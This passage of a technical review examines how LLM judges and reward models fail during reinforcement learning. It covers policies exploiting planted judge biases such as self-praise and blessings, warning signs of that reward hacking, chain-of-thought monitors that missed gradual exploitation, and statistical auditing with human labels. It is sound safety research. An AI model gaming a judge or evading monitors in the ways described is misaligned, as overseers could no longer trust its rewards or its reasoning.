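| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.41 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.89 |

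The design in the top row comes from RewardBench. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4o's rewrites 407, while the wrong answers were longer than the human ones. A reward model could therefore pass by recognising style, so passing is weak evidence of how it will rank many answers written in a similar way. Using several answers from different models worked much better, and the last figure rose to 0.94 under a stricter scoring rule that required a right answer to outscore every wrong one.

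These results may overstate how well the best tests work, because Kim and colleagues used the same 500 problems to build the tests and to measure $\gamma$. A test that closely matched $\gamma$ also didn't necessarily predict reinforcement learning results best. One test had an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for policies trained with PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 on those policies.

A judge can also look accurate because its scores reflect which prompts got poor answers, even if they don't show which answer to each prompt is best. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Over all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. But most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, since some prompts got poor answers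 from every model. Once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, leaving only differences between answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27.

Best-of-n depends only on this smaller figure. Landesberg measures its value as the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

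$Q$ is the average reference score of the answers picked by the judge, by random choice or by a perfect judge. GPT-5's recovery was 21%, partly because it gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. If four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, its choice has an expected score of 0.74, the same as a random pick. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. However, some of those pairs were deliberately easy, and the improvement didn't always carry over to choosing among four answers.

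Landesberg studied selection rather than training, but GRPO also subtracts the average reward of the answers to each prompt, so agreement about which prompts score higher should be equally useless there. A developer can avoid relying on such agreement by testing a judge on several answers to the same prompt. But a test made before training cannot include the answers that the policy will later learn to write.

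### Warning signs during training

Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalisation gap uses the policy's own probabilities as a warning sign. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigns to each answer $y$ with the rubric in view, $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$, and without it, $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$. The gap is the average difference:

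$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(y) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(y)\big]$$

If an answer averages −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, it contributes −0.3 to the gap. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote these answers with the rubric in view. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric. If the policy instead learns tricks that work only on the judge, its ordinary answers probably become less like those it writes with the rubric, and the gap either stops closing or widens.

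In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that reward. With the weak judge, the gap peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or reversed, while the training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The check needs no other model, so it costs far less than a panel of three strong judges.

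But an error of a hundred steps is large in a run of about 450, and two quantities that both rise for most of a run will be highly correlated anyway. The gap also can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training, even though the panel by then preferred the original model's answers on most prompts when it judged without the rubric.

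To test a warning system, researchers need training runs in which they know when exploitation began. Wang and colleagues produce such runs in CHERRL, an environment where they plant biases in a judge. One judge gives each answer an ordinary rubric score, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trains on the sum, while the researchers track the score and the bonus separately.

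The researchers planted four features in each of two datasets, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The onset of exploitation is the earliest step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature have both passed set thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 pairs and took the most common result.

They then gave a language-model agent the training logs, which included prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the separate parts of each score. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often it appeared and narrowed down when it had spread. The table compares the agent's best version with a chain-of-thought monitor that checked each training step separately.

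| Dataset and planted feature | Onset (range over thresholds) | Agent's estimate | Monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions: fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Health: blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health: particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
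| Health: self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

The agent was wrong by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where exploitation spread slowly and the onset is uncertain. But each run had only one planted bias, and all six contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also had logs from both before and after the onset, and dating a problem afterwards is easier than noticing it as it starts.

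The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if that feature was already more strongly associated with successful answers. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of each feature appearing in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. The policy had exploited the three features with the highest ratios (0.91 to 1.09) by step 116, but did not exploit the three with the lowest (0.53 to 0.86) until step 301 or later. The earliest exploits may therefore be the hardest to distinguish from real improvement.

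Standard benchmarks can also miss a failing judge. After the policy learned to exploit a planted bias by praising its own answers to instructions, it scored 23.7 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it looked better, scoring 10.5 compared with 8.5.

The reasoning that a policy writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, can provide separate evidence if training doesn't reward it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. If a grader could read the reasoning, the policy might learn to write reassuring thoughts before a bad answer if that raised its score. When the grader sees only the answer, the reward puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, so a plan to fool the grader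 is more likely to stay visible to a separate monitor. This protection is incomplete, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. A policy can also drift into a habit such as self-praise without planning it. Wang and colleagues think their monitors missed half the runs because gradual changes in style don't show up in any single step.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

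Afrin and Shihab proved that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, so human labels are still necessary. But a small sample of human labels can be enough. Prediction-powered inference, like Wang and Li's method, uses the errors that people find in the sample to correct the judge's scores on a much larger set.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the estimator for pass-or-fail labels. Let $s$ be the human label and $\tilde s$ the judge's verdict, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the judge grades $N$ answers and both the judge and people grade another $n$, the estimated pass rate is

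$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. People then label 400 other answers and pass 284 of them (71%), while the judge passes 332 of the same 400 (83%). The judge's pass rate is therefore 12 points too high, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 82 − 12 = 70%.

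To find the margin of error, we also need to know how often they disagreed. Say that the judge passed 56 answers that people failed and failed 8 that people passed. The estimator's variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n} = \frac{0.148}{10000} + \frac{0.146}{400} \approx 0.00038$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 3.8 percentage points either way. The 400 human labels alone would give 4.4 points.

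A poor judge can make the corrected estimate worse than an estimate from the human labels alone, because the correction adds noise. Dorner and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of the two estimates, with the weight chosen to minimise the variance. In the example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.69, which reduces the margin to 3.6 points. Matching that margin with human labels alone would take about 600 labels, so using the judge reduces the number needed by a third.

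When the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers, the largest possible saving depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and the human labels:

$$\text{saving} = \rho^2$$

For pass-or-fail labels, $\rho$ equals the Matthews correlation coefficient that Kenton and colleagues tracked during debate training. In the invented example used to explain that coefficient, exploitation lowered it from 0.66 to 0.20, which would reduce the saving in human labels from about 43% to 4%. A judge therefore saves the fewest labels in an audit when the policy has learned to exploit it, which is when the audit matters most.

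### Why a weaker judge saves at most half

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit holds however many answers the judge grades.

For example, a policy may answer correctly 90% of the time, while the judge accepts 80% of its answers, all of them correct, and rejects the other 20%, half of which are also correct. The judge's verdicts are then correct 90% of the time, as often as the policy's answers. The verdicts have a correlation of 0.67 with the truth, so using the judge saves 44% of the labels. If the policy and judge are both correct 99% of the time, and the judge again errs only by rejecting correct answers, the saving is nearly 50%.

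The proof assumes that human labels and the judge's verdicts are pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the final estimate is unbiased. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give numerical scores. The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is better than the policy, and a judge may check answers more accurately than it can write them. But in tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Dorner and colleagues rarely found that a judge saved more than half of the human labels. Savings that large appeared only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

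Skipping the correction is risky even when the judge usually agrees with people. A judge with 85% agreement can overrate one model by up to 15 points and underrate another by the same amount. Without more information about the judge's errors, a ranking of two models is safe only if their scores differ by more than 30 points.

Such errors can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets five of the other 20 right and B gets 15. A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes and scores 95, while B shares five and scores 85. B is more accurate but scores lower because it loses marks wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. The same could happen to a policy that becomes more accurate than its judge during training.

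### Choosing which answers people label

The limit of one half assumes that people label answers at random, but a developer can do better by choosing which answers they label. In the example of the policy that is right 90% of the time, every accepted answer is right, so labelling those adds no information. If people labelled only rejected answers, each label would be worth nine from a random sample. But the developer couldn't know in advance that every accepted answer was right, and exploitation produces wrongly accepted answers, so people have to keep checking some of the accepted ones.

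Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, turn this into a procedure for labelling answers as they arrive. It starts by choosing answers at random until people have labelled at least 30. From those labels, it learns to predict the human verdict from the judges' scores and other information about the answer, and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The chance of sending an answer to a person is then

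$$\pi = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\tau}, \quad \text{kept between a fixed minimum and 1}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of the human label, and $\tau$ sets the overall labelling rate to fit the budget. $\hat\sigma$ is 0.5 for an answer that people would pass half the time and 0.14 for one that they would pass 98% of the time, so people see the second kind about a quarter as often. The minimum ensures that they see some answers of every kind. Weighting each human label by $1/\pi$ corrects for the uneven selection, as in Wang and Li's method.

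The procedure also lets a developer check the results after every label. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable only if the developer fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. To prevent this, the method makes a running bet against each possible pass rate. The bet against the true rate does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its original stake. The method rules out any rate whose bet reaches that level, and the remaining rates form an interval that is valid whenever the developer stops.

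On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. The best competing method needed about 1,100. But a developer who fixed the sample size in advance could get an ordinary 95% interval that narrow from about 385 random labels, without a judge. In this case, being able to stop at any time adds more labels than the judge saves.

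The method also assumes that the answers come from one fixed source. A policy in training changes at every step, so a developer would have to audit each checkpoint separately. For best-of-n, where the policy stays fixed, *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses an audit set to estimate how true quality varies with an answer's rank under the proxy score. It then uses that estimate to limit the number of samples.

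### How many labels does it take to find the peak?

To find out whether a policy has passed its best point, a developer has to compare at least two checkpoints. Suppose that people label a random sample of answers from each as pass or fail, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the usual 5% significance level. If the pass rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of labels per checkpoint is roughly

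$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a collapse takes few human labels. In one of Wang's mathematics experiments, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, and about 20 labels per checkpoint would have been enough to detect the drop. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes about 1,370 labels per checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge policy lost 1.6 points on HealthBench after its peak, and detecting a fall of that size from a 70% pass rate would take about 13,000 labels per checkpoint.

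The earlier cost comparison included $2,600 for an audit of 2,000 human labels. If those labels were divided between two checkpoints, the audit would miss a five-point fall about one time in three. If the judge reduced the number of labels needed by a third, the audit would miss the fall about one time in six. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints should help further, because differences in difficulty between prompts would largely cancel out. But a developer who doesn't know where the peak is has to test more than two checkpoints, and each one needs its own labels.
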